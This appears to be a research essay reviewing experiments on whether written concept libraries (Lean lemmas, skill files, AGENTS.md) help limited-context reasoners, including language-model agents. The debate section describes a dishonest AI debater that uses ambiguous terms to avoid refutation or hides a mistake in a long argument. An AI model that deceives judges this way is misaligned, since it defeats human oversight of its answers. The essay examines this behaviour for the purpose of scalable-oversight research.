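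Lean can check that a proof follows from the definitions, but it can't check that the definitions are the ones people intended. Suppose someone defines a whole number *n* as even if *n* = 2*k* for some number *k*, but forgets to require that *k* be whole. Every whole number is then even, because *k* can be a fraction. Lean will still accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A contributor who sees only this lemma has no reason to suspect a mistake, but trying the definition on 3 would reveal the mistake at once.

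Later projects have divided the labour similarly. Terence Tao, who led one of them, estimated that he wrote only about 5% of the code. To his surprise, he spent most of his time organising the blueprint and coordinating the other contributors. He found this encouraging because it suggested that mathematicians could lead such projects without being expert programmers, though he thought they might still need to know enough Lean to state the lemmas.

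The contributors also had to know how to write proofs in Lean, and many were trained mathematicians. They could spend days on a lemma and use mathlib, a large shared library that other people maintain. The experiment shows that skilled readers can contribute without understanding the whole proof, but it doesn't show that someone without their training could do the same in 15 minutes.

### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

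*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with a much stricter time limit. From September to November 2018, 103 programmers worked on mathematical problems that required them to write code. One of the easier problems was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes, then left the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem.

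Players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans thought that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. They conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at problems like these than one player working alone. They caution that they ran no proper comparison, that players might improve with practice, and that many problems received only a few turns.

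A participant said that in some turns they opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole ten minutes reading. In other turns, the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which they could finish in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

Some players began to mark which notes were worth reading, or spent their turns tidying the document and listing next steps. These habits are the beginning of a library, but each document served only one problem, and the players had no shared store of tested pieces to start from. The relay therefore tested notes more than it tested a concept library.

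The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found. Checking that line meant understanding both the problem and the program, which took more than ten minutes. Lean rejects a faulty proof of a lemma as soon as someone submits it, but the relay players could automatically check only the final answer.

If the primality test had come with a few cases, such as "7 is prime, 9 is not", the next player could have checked it in seconds. But someone would still have had to decide that a primality test was the right piece to ask for. In the Lean projects, organisers who knew the proof made this kind of decision, while in the relay it was made by whichever player had the document open.

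### Correct definitions, wrong uses

Language models can have trouble using even a definition they wrote themselves. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4o correctly explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme (alternate lines rhyme). When it had to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that it didn't.

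The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. These are the results for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

| Task | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | about 28%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
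| Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report the first figure as 0.55, because they double the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

The researchers argue that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding in people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write it wrongly too. A model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it in ways that human misunderstandings don't predict. So an editor can't tell whether a model has understood a library entry by having the model restate it. Even a few correct answers are weak evidence. When they counted only concepts that a model had defined and applied correctly several times, the researchers found that its later answers were only modestly better.

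These numbers are limited evidence. The models are all old, and no group of people took the same tests; the study only gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. The models also wrote their own definitions, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done with a carefully written entry. The rhyming example may have as much to do with recognising sounds from text as with understanding ABAB.

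In a separate test, models produced either an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. This suggests that some of the inconsistency is fixable. But DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, was no better than the other models at using the concepts it had defined.

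### Novices in a biology laboratory

Physical work adds another difficulty because readers have to turn the words into movements and judge what they see. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

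The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

The models may have helped somewhat with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

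Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, more than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. They add that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The least experienced readers of a library would have the same problem.

Everyone in the trial could read, watch videos and try again as often as they liked, so it measures only what a language model added and doesn't cleanly test text against practice. The cell culture result counts slightly against Collins's findings with lasers. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed without one. Videos and repeated attempts may replace some of what a visit to a working laboratory provides, but a reasoner with 15 minutes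 would have time for neither.

### Definitions that change during an argument

The writers so far have been trying to help, but in a debate one side may benefit if readers understand the same words differently. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in 2019 on how non-experts can get correct answers from experts who argue with each other. They found that a dishonest debater could avoid refutation by using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning later.

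For example, suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the claim into two smaller ones, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater can answer a challenge to the first by listing 2, 3 and 5, and a challenge to the second by listing 5 and 7. Each answer is correct if "between" includes the end points, but the total counts 5 twice. If "between" leaves out the end points, both smaller claims are false.

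A judge who sees only one of the smaller claims can't catch this. A library entry could resolve this case by fixing one meaning of "between". But removing every ambiguity in advance would be too hard, since the writers would have to foresee every term that someone might exploit.

The team's solution was cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier version of the opponent that has not seen the later argument, and quote the reply. If the earlier version says that "between" includes the end points, the opponent can't change this later to suit a new challenge. A library written by models could similarly keep a copy of each entry's author for readers to question. The team was looking for weaknesses in the rules of debate, so its example shows that changing a definition in this way is possible, but not how often it would work.

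Clear definitions aren't always enough. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a dishonest debater who gives a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. Readers may understand every term in such an argument and still be unable to say what is wrong with it.

### Which readers need more than a definition

A definition alone seems to be enough for readers who already know the terms it uses and have some way to check their work. Lean contributors are the clearest case. Chopra's students had no way to check their work and still did nearly as well as their teachers, but they only had to combine ordinary words like "wings" and "thorns".

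Worked cases matter when the definition is incomplete, when its terms have unclear boundaries, or when the reader can repeat it but not use it. They can also reveal a bad definition, as the number 3 does for the faulty definition of "even". Practice matters most for physical skills and for learning when a concept applies, and none of these experiments shows that reading can replace it there. Even the players in Tessler's chains, who relied most on written advice, had two lives to try it out.

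No study here gave short-context reasoners a library and then increased the number of unfamiliar concepts they needed at once. A good test would use concepts readers can't already know, such as the rules of an invented game or results newer than a model's training data. A writer with plenty of time would learn the concepts and write the entries. New readers would then have ten minutes, or a fixed number of tokens, to read and solve problems. One group would get no help, another would get the definitions, a third would get the definitions with worked cases, and a fourth would practise with feedback instead.

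The result to look at is how much of the writer's advantage the readers gain:

(score with help − score without help) / (writer's score − score without help)

If the writer scores 90%, readers without the definitions score 50%, and readers with them score 80%, the definitions have closed three quarters of the 40-point gap between readers and writer.

The most important comparison is between problems that need one unfamiliar concept and problems that need 3, 10 or 30. If a reader applies each concept correctly 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, they will get everything right 86% of the time with 3 concepts, 60% with 10 and 21% with 30. Checking each step could prevent much of this decline, so some readers should also be able to test intermediate results, as Lean contributors can.

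In half of the problems, readers should have to find the right entries for themselves. Otherwise the test would leave out the difficulty faced by Ryle's chess player, who knows every maxim but not which one to use. Some readers should also check solutions that contain mistakes, because a reader might learn to follow an entry without learning to notice when someone else has misused it.

If readers given definitions keep most of the writer's advantage as the number of concepts grows, Christiano's claim will look much stronger. If they lose it but worked cases restore it, a library could still help, though its readers would need longer contexts. The strongest evidence against relying on a library would be if only the readers who practised came close to the writer, and they needed far more than ten minutes to do so.

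## Do libraries written by AI systems help, and can they be kept in order?

People wrote most of the definitions, messages and notes in those experiments. A library for millions of model calls would need more entries than people have time to write, so models would have to write and revise most of them. If the main problem with XCON and Cyc was the price of human labour, cheap model labour should solve it. But if the problem was keeping thousands of entries correct and easy to find, models could make it worse by writing entries faster.

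### How DreamCoder grew a library

Library learning covers automatic methods that find recurring pieces in solutions, name them and store them for reuse. The best-known example is older than today's language models. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, described a system that learns to solve problems by writing short programs. Each problem consists of a few examples, such as some lists of numbers and the same lists in order. The system starts with a small set of basic functions and repeats three steps:

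1. **Solve.** It searches for programs that fit the examples, starting with those that a neural network rates as most likely.
2. **Compress.** It looks for pieces that recur in the programs it found, and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions.
3. **Retrain.** It trains the network to predict which functions a problem will need. The training problems include the real ones and others that the system makes up by combining library functions at random.

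In the second step, the system tries to make the library plus all the programs that use it as short as possible. Ellis and colleagues illustrate this with one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from every number. In a simplified notation, where `nil` is the empty list and `join` puts an item at the front of a list, they look like this:

- `double(list) = if(empty(list), nil, join(first(list) × 2, double(rest(list))))`
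- `lower(list) = if(empty(list), nil, join(first(list) − 1, lower(rest(list))))`

If every name, number and operation to the right of the equals sign counts as one symbol, each program has 12 symbols, which makes 24 in total. The programs differ only in what they do to each number, so the system can store the rest as a function called `map`:

- `map(g, list) = if(empty(list), nil, join(g(first(list)), map(g, rest(list))))`

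This also has 12 symbols, but the two programs shrink to `map(× 2, list)` and `map(− 1, list)`, with 4 symbols each, so the new total is 20. With ten such programs, storing `map` reduces the total from 120 to 52. With only one, it would raise the total from 12 to 16, so the system has no reason to store a piece it has used only once.

Real solutions rarely look this similar, so DreamCoder has to rewrite them in equivalent forms to find the shared piece. Its version of this example had about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings.

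The library made a large difference. After six rounds, DreamCoder could sort a list with five function calls. One of those functions found the *n*th largest number, using functions DreamCoder had learned earlier. The same program takes 32 calls with only the original functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. On 108 text-editing problems, the system solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Removing either the library step or the network made it do worse on new problems.

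The network matters because a longer library gives the search more to choose from. The search grows roughly as *b*ᵈ, where *d* is the number of calls in the solution and *b* is the number of functions that seem likely at each call. Suppose a solution takes 6 calls and 10 functions seem likely at each, which gives a million combinations. If 10 new functions shorten the solution to 3 calls, there are 20³, or 8,000. But if the library also contains 100 useless functions that seem just as likely, there are 120³, or about 1.7 million, which is more than without a library.

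People may find some of these learned functions easy to understand. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) asked people to describe 500 patterns of red squares on a small grid and had DreamCoder write programs that drew them. Patterns that people described briefly also had short programs, but only when DreamCoder could add functions to its library. This suggests that the functions it learned overlap with concepts people already use. But the researchers chose patterns that people tend to expect, and the overlap might be much smaller in a field that people don't have words for yet.

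### Simple concepts first

DreamCoder arrived at sorting by reaching a deep concept in shallow steps, much as a team of short-context reasoners would have to. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, in *Constructing Deep Concepts through Shallow Search*, studied when people manage this. Participants saw six animated examples of a hidden rule, which was to multiply a quantity by the number of stripes on an object and then subtract the number of spots. With two stripes and one spot, for example, 3 becomes 5.

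One group first saw three examples that multiplication alone could explain, then three that involved spots. Most worked out the multiplication and then the full rule. The other group saw the same examples, but with the three that involved spots first. They struggled, and either proposed complicated rules with many alternatives or said they didn't know.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with a computer model that can search only for fairly simple ideas. It stores the ideas that work and then treats each one as a single piece, so it can build ideas much more complex than any it could find in one search. The model predicted people's failures as well as their successes.

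This is encouraging for Christiano's idea, because it means a limited reasoner can reach a complex concept if the simpler ones are already stored. But the order in which people saw the evidence mattered a great deal, and those who had formed an unsuitable simple concept found it hard to give up. A team whose workers see the evidence in a random order might fill its library with such concepts early on. The participants also remembered their own earlier ideas, whereas a fresh worker has to find and understand an entry that someone else wrote.

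### Lemmas that were hardly ever reused

Language models made it possible to build libraries for much harder problems, and researchers reported better scores for several systems. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether the library was responsible for the scores of two of these systems.

The first, LEGO-Prover, has a language model write formal proofs that a proof checker verifies, while a second process proves small lemmas and stores them for later use. The system accumulated more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs, and exactly one appeared word for word in two different proofs. In a small test of 12 problems, the system solved only one fewer when each problem had its own library instead of a shared one.

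The second system, TroVE, writes Python functions for mathematics questions. It kept 15 functions, and its correct answers to 3,201 questions reused them three times in all. One function, which tests whether a number is prime, accounted for two of those uses. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues turned off reuse but allowed the same number of attempts, accuracy rose on three of the four topics they tested.

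In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), the same researchers compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that asks the model for a proof directly. An attempt with LEGO-Prover uses about 6 times as much computing as an attempt with the simpler method, or 14 times with one of the models. The table gives the share of problems each method solved:

| Model | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same amount of computing |
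|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |

The rows cover different sets of problems, so they can't be compared with each other. Within each row, any advantage LEGO-Prover had disappears when the simpler method is allowed the same amount of computing.

The model used the lemmas it received, sometimes copying them into a proof, but a lemma that helped with one problem almost never helped with another. One likely reason is that LEGO-Prover stores lemmas that might be useful later, whereas DreamCoder stores pieces that have already recurred in several solutions.

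These results are serious evidence against model-written libraries, but they have limits. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE shared too few needs that standard Python libraries didn't already meet. The models are also old, and a stronger one might write more general lemmas.

### Concepts in ordinary language

Library entries can be general concepts as well as code or formal lemmas. LaSR, the system in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (2024), looks for formulas that fit a set of measurements. A language model suggests general concepts based on the search so far, and these guide the search for further formulas. LaSR did better than earlier methods at recovering a standard set of physics equations.

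The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee the concepts are correct or consistent with each other. A concept may speed up the search because of a quirk of the model or data, and then mislead a scientist who reads it as an explanation. A better score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is suitable for the inspectors in Christiano's scheme to use.

Skill files are a more common kind of written library. A skill is a folder with a page of instructions for one type of task, often with scripts or reference material. An agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) sees a short description of each skill and chooses which to open. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills that contributors had written or taken from public collections. They ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without the skills, and used automatic tests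 to decide whether each attempt succeeded.

Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7 points), probably because the models had already learned more of the mathematics they needed. In one task, the agents had to work out which river stations had flooded. The skill specified the statistical distribution that US government hydrologists use for this, and the success rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

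These results suggest that a reader can benefit a lot from a few pages it hasn't seen before. But some of the skills fit their tasks very closely. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that three skills for a flooding task gave the data's address, instructions for downloading it and code for counting the days, which together were almost a step-by-step solution. Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained answers to a particular task, but a skill without the answer can still be of little use for other tasks. They also didn't compare the skills with other text of the same length.

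### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had models write the skills. One session received a task and instructions to write skills for tasks of that type without solving it. A second session, with no memory of the first, then tried to solve the task with only those skills. This closely resembles one short-context reasoner writing a library entry for the next.

| Model | No skills | Skills from contributors | Skills the model wrote |
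|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The models scored 8 to 12 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with none. The researchers read the records of a small number of runs to find out why. In ten of the twelve GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs they read, the agent never looked at the skills. In one Claude run, the skill-writing session used up the available time. Claude had already produced a correct solution, but had put it in a temporary folder because its instructions told it not to solve the task.

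The table is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of the writing than it seems. An entry that nobody opens can't make an answer worse, so some of the drop must come from the test setup. Missing runs, which counted as failures, explain very little of it. If all of them had succeeded, scores would have risen by only about one point for Claude and GPT-5.5 and three for Gemini.

The size of the effect also differs between versions of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a drop of only 1.3 points on an earlier version and calls for independent replication. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that tasks, skills and instructions have changed between versions, so scores from different papers can't be compared directly. In both versions, models gained nothing on average from skills they had written themselves.

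In the clearest success for a self-written skill, the task was to stop parts of a web page from jumping around. The skill listed the exact components at fault and the order in which to fix them, so it in effect gave away the answer and would not have helped with any other page.

### When the right entry is hard to find

In SkillsBench, each task came with a handful of relevant skills. A working library would contain thousands of entries, most of them irrelevant to any one task. Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and made the SkillsBench tasks more realistic in stages. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

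| What the agent has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to open them all | 55.4% |
| The right skills, free to open them or not | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search over all 34,000 skills, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| A search over all the skills except the right ones | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

The right skills add 20 points when the agent is made to read them, but less than 5 when it has to find them itself, even though they are all still in the library.

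Part of the loss comes from search failing to find the right skills. The best method let the agent try several queries and look through the results, but its top five results contained only about 66% of the right skills, compared with 27% for plain keyword search. Another part comes from agents not opening relevant skills that are available to them. Claude opened all the right skills in only 49% of runs when those were the only skills available, and in 31% when there were irrelevant ones as well.

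Irrelevant entries can also do harm. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse when they searched a library that lacked the right skills than when they had no library. Liu and colleagues think the models wasted effort on irrelevant instructions.

The same study found that an agent could recover much of the lost performance by first exploring the task and then rewriting the skills it had found to suit it, provided those skills were reasonably relevant to begin with. On a separate set of tasks not designed with skills in mind, searching for skills and then rewriting them raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. However, a reasoner with 15 minutes may not have time to explore and rewrite.

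### When entries crowd each other out

Even relevant entries can interfere with each other. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10. Skills of short or moderate length added about 20 points, and the longest added less than one, although only five tasks had skills that long. Tasks that need more explanation may simply be harder, so these comparisons don't prove that length caused the difference. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is better evidence because it kept the tasks and the right skills the same. When they added irrelevant skills to bring the total to five, Claude's success rate fell by almost 8 points, though Qwen's rose by 2.

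A similar problem arises with the instruction files, often named AGENTS.md, that many programmers now keep in their code repositories. These files describe how the code is organised and how to test it, and the agent reads them at the start of every task. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from less well-known ones.

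Files written by models lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while files written by the repositories' developers raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. The models' files raised the cost of a task by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

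The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned a certain package installation tool, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. Nearly all the files from three of the four models included an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Agents can list the folders themselves, so the overview takes up space without adding knowledge.

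The study covered only Python, which the models know well. In the second set of tasks, the agents received detailed descriptions that may have supplied some of the information a good file would contain. The evidence on cost is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study that found efficiency gains with OpenAI's Codex agents but did not control for how the agents received the file.

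Skill files and repository files give such different results that format can hardly be the reason. The agents needed the hydrologists' distribution and were unlikely to think of it themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent can't already find in the repository, such as unusual conventions. An editor could apply the same rule to any library by checking how well readers do without each entry.

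### How detail gets lost

One way to improve such files is to keep revising them as agents gain experience. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that continual learning methods might help, and cite Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agentic Context Engineering, two systems from 2025 in which a model builds up notes as it works.

A model that rewrites its notes may drop details that seemed unimportant at the time. These small losses build up over many rewrites, as small misunderstandings do when work passes from one worker to the next. Editors can avoid much of this loss by changing one entry at a time and keeping the old versions.

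Models can also leave out a crucial detail when they first write an entry. One SkillsBench task involved measuring vital signs with radar. The contributors' skill made several checks, including a second calculation to confirm the result. A model-written skill for the same task left out this calculation. It tested for implausible results, but the limits were so wide that its own implausible output passed.

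### How a false entry spreads

A wrong entry in a shared library can affect everyone who reads it, while one worker's wrong answer usually affects a single task. In another SkillsBench task, agents had to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. A model wrote a skill that included a critical warning that the scan was in millimetres and a script to convert the units. Both agents that used the skill ran the script without questioning it and did everything else correctly, but the masses they submitted were wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The contributors' skill included a warning not to assume millimetres.

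Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres, so the model's reading was more defensible than it first looked. But the agents had not compared the two readings, and they would have followed a plainly false claim just as readily.

Voting would not have caught this. It let Meyerson and colleagues' model calls finish a million-step puzzle because different calls rarely made the same mistake. Calls that all read the same false entry are likely to make the same mistake, so even a unanimous vote is very weak evidence that the answer is right. Some workers should therefore solve a sample of problems without the library, so that someone can check whether their answers differ from those of workers who used it.

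### How mathlib stays in order

Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics behind the Lean projects, shows what good upkeep requires. Anyone can propose a change, but maintainers have to approve it, and Lean checks every proof that the change affects.

If mathlib had contained the faulty definition of "even" that covers every whole number, and someone corrected it, Lean would recheck everything that relied on it. The proof that the sum of two even numbers is even would need little or no repair. A proof that 3 is even would fail, and Lean would report exactly where. In MYCIN, by contrast, engineers found bad interactions between rules by running old cases, and could miss any that the cases didn't cover.

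This removes one of the difficulties that expert systems faced, finding out how a change affects everything else. People who understand the mathematics still have to judge whether a definition captures the intended idea, whether it is general enough, and whether the library already has the same idea under another name.

For libraries in ordinary language, the closest thing to a proof checker is the kind of test SkillsBench uses, in which agents attempt the same tasks with and without an entry. This works when a program can check the results, but it takes many runs. Li and colleagues needed 522 runs for each combination of model and software, 9,396 in total, to test the skills for 87 tasks. After changing one skill, editors need to rerun only the tasks that use it, provided they know which tasks those are.

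### Whether the bottleneck has gone or moved

Writing entries is no longer the slow part. Li and colleagues counted more than two million public skills in 2026, compared with about 37,000 in a count from that January. On the busiest day, people and models added 33,692. The average skill scored 6.2 out of 12 for quality, while those in SkillsBench averaged 10.1.

Human reviewers spent at least 30 minutes on each task submitted to SkillsBench that passed the automatic checks. Reviewing that one day's additions at 30 minutes per skill would take about 16,800 hours, or more than eight years for one full-time reviewer. Not every skill needs review, since many must be near-copies or of no interest to anyone, but someone has to decide which ones to keep, and there will be more to sort as skills become easier to write.

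It may be possible to automate the checking too. To find out, researchers could have models build and maintain a library for several months in a field that keeps changing, and compare four groups on new tasks:

- models without a library
- models without a library that may use as much extra computing as the library costs, including the cost of writing it
- models with the library
- models that have received further training on the same experience that went into the library, but have no written entries

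The second group is included because LEGO-Prover's advantage turned out to come from extra computing. The fourth group tests whether the knowledge would be better left in trained weights. Further training avoids having to find the right entry, but people can't read the result, and Li and colleagues point out that repeating the training for every field is expensive. A skill file can also be moved from one model to another.

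The researchers should plant some false entries in the library without telling the models, and record how long each one stays there and how many readers use it. They should also record the hours people spend checking, then let the library grow to ten times its size.

The bottleneck would be gone if the library group kept outscoring the first two groups as the library grew, the planted errors disappeared before many readers had used them, and people spent about as many hours checking as before. If the scores held up only because checking hours also grew tenfold, the bottleneck would have moved from writing to checking. At half an hour per entry, for example, checking would take 500 hours for 1,000 entries and 5,000 for 10,000. If the library group fell behind as the library grew despite this checking, that would suggest a problem with retrieval or crowding.

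The outcome could depend on the choice of field. In programming, automatic tests would catch many of the planted errors, and the models might need very little human help. The researchers should therefore include at least one field in which no program can reject a bad entry, such as judging which research directions are promising, because an overseer would rely most on the library being right in such a field.
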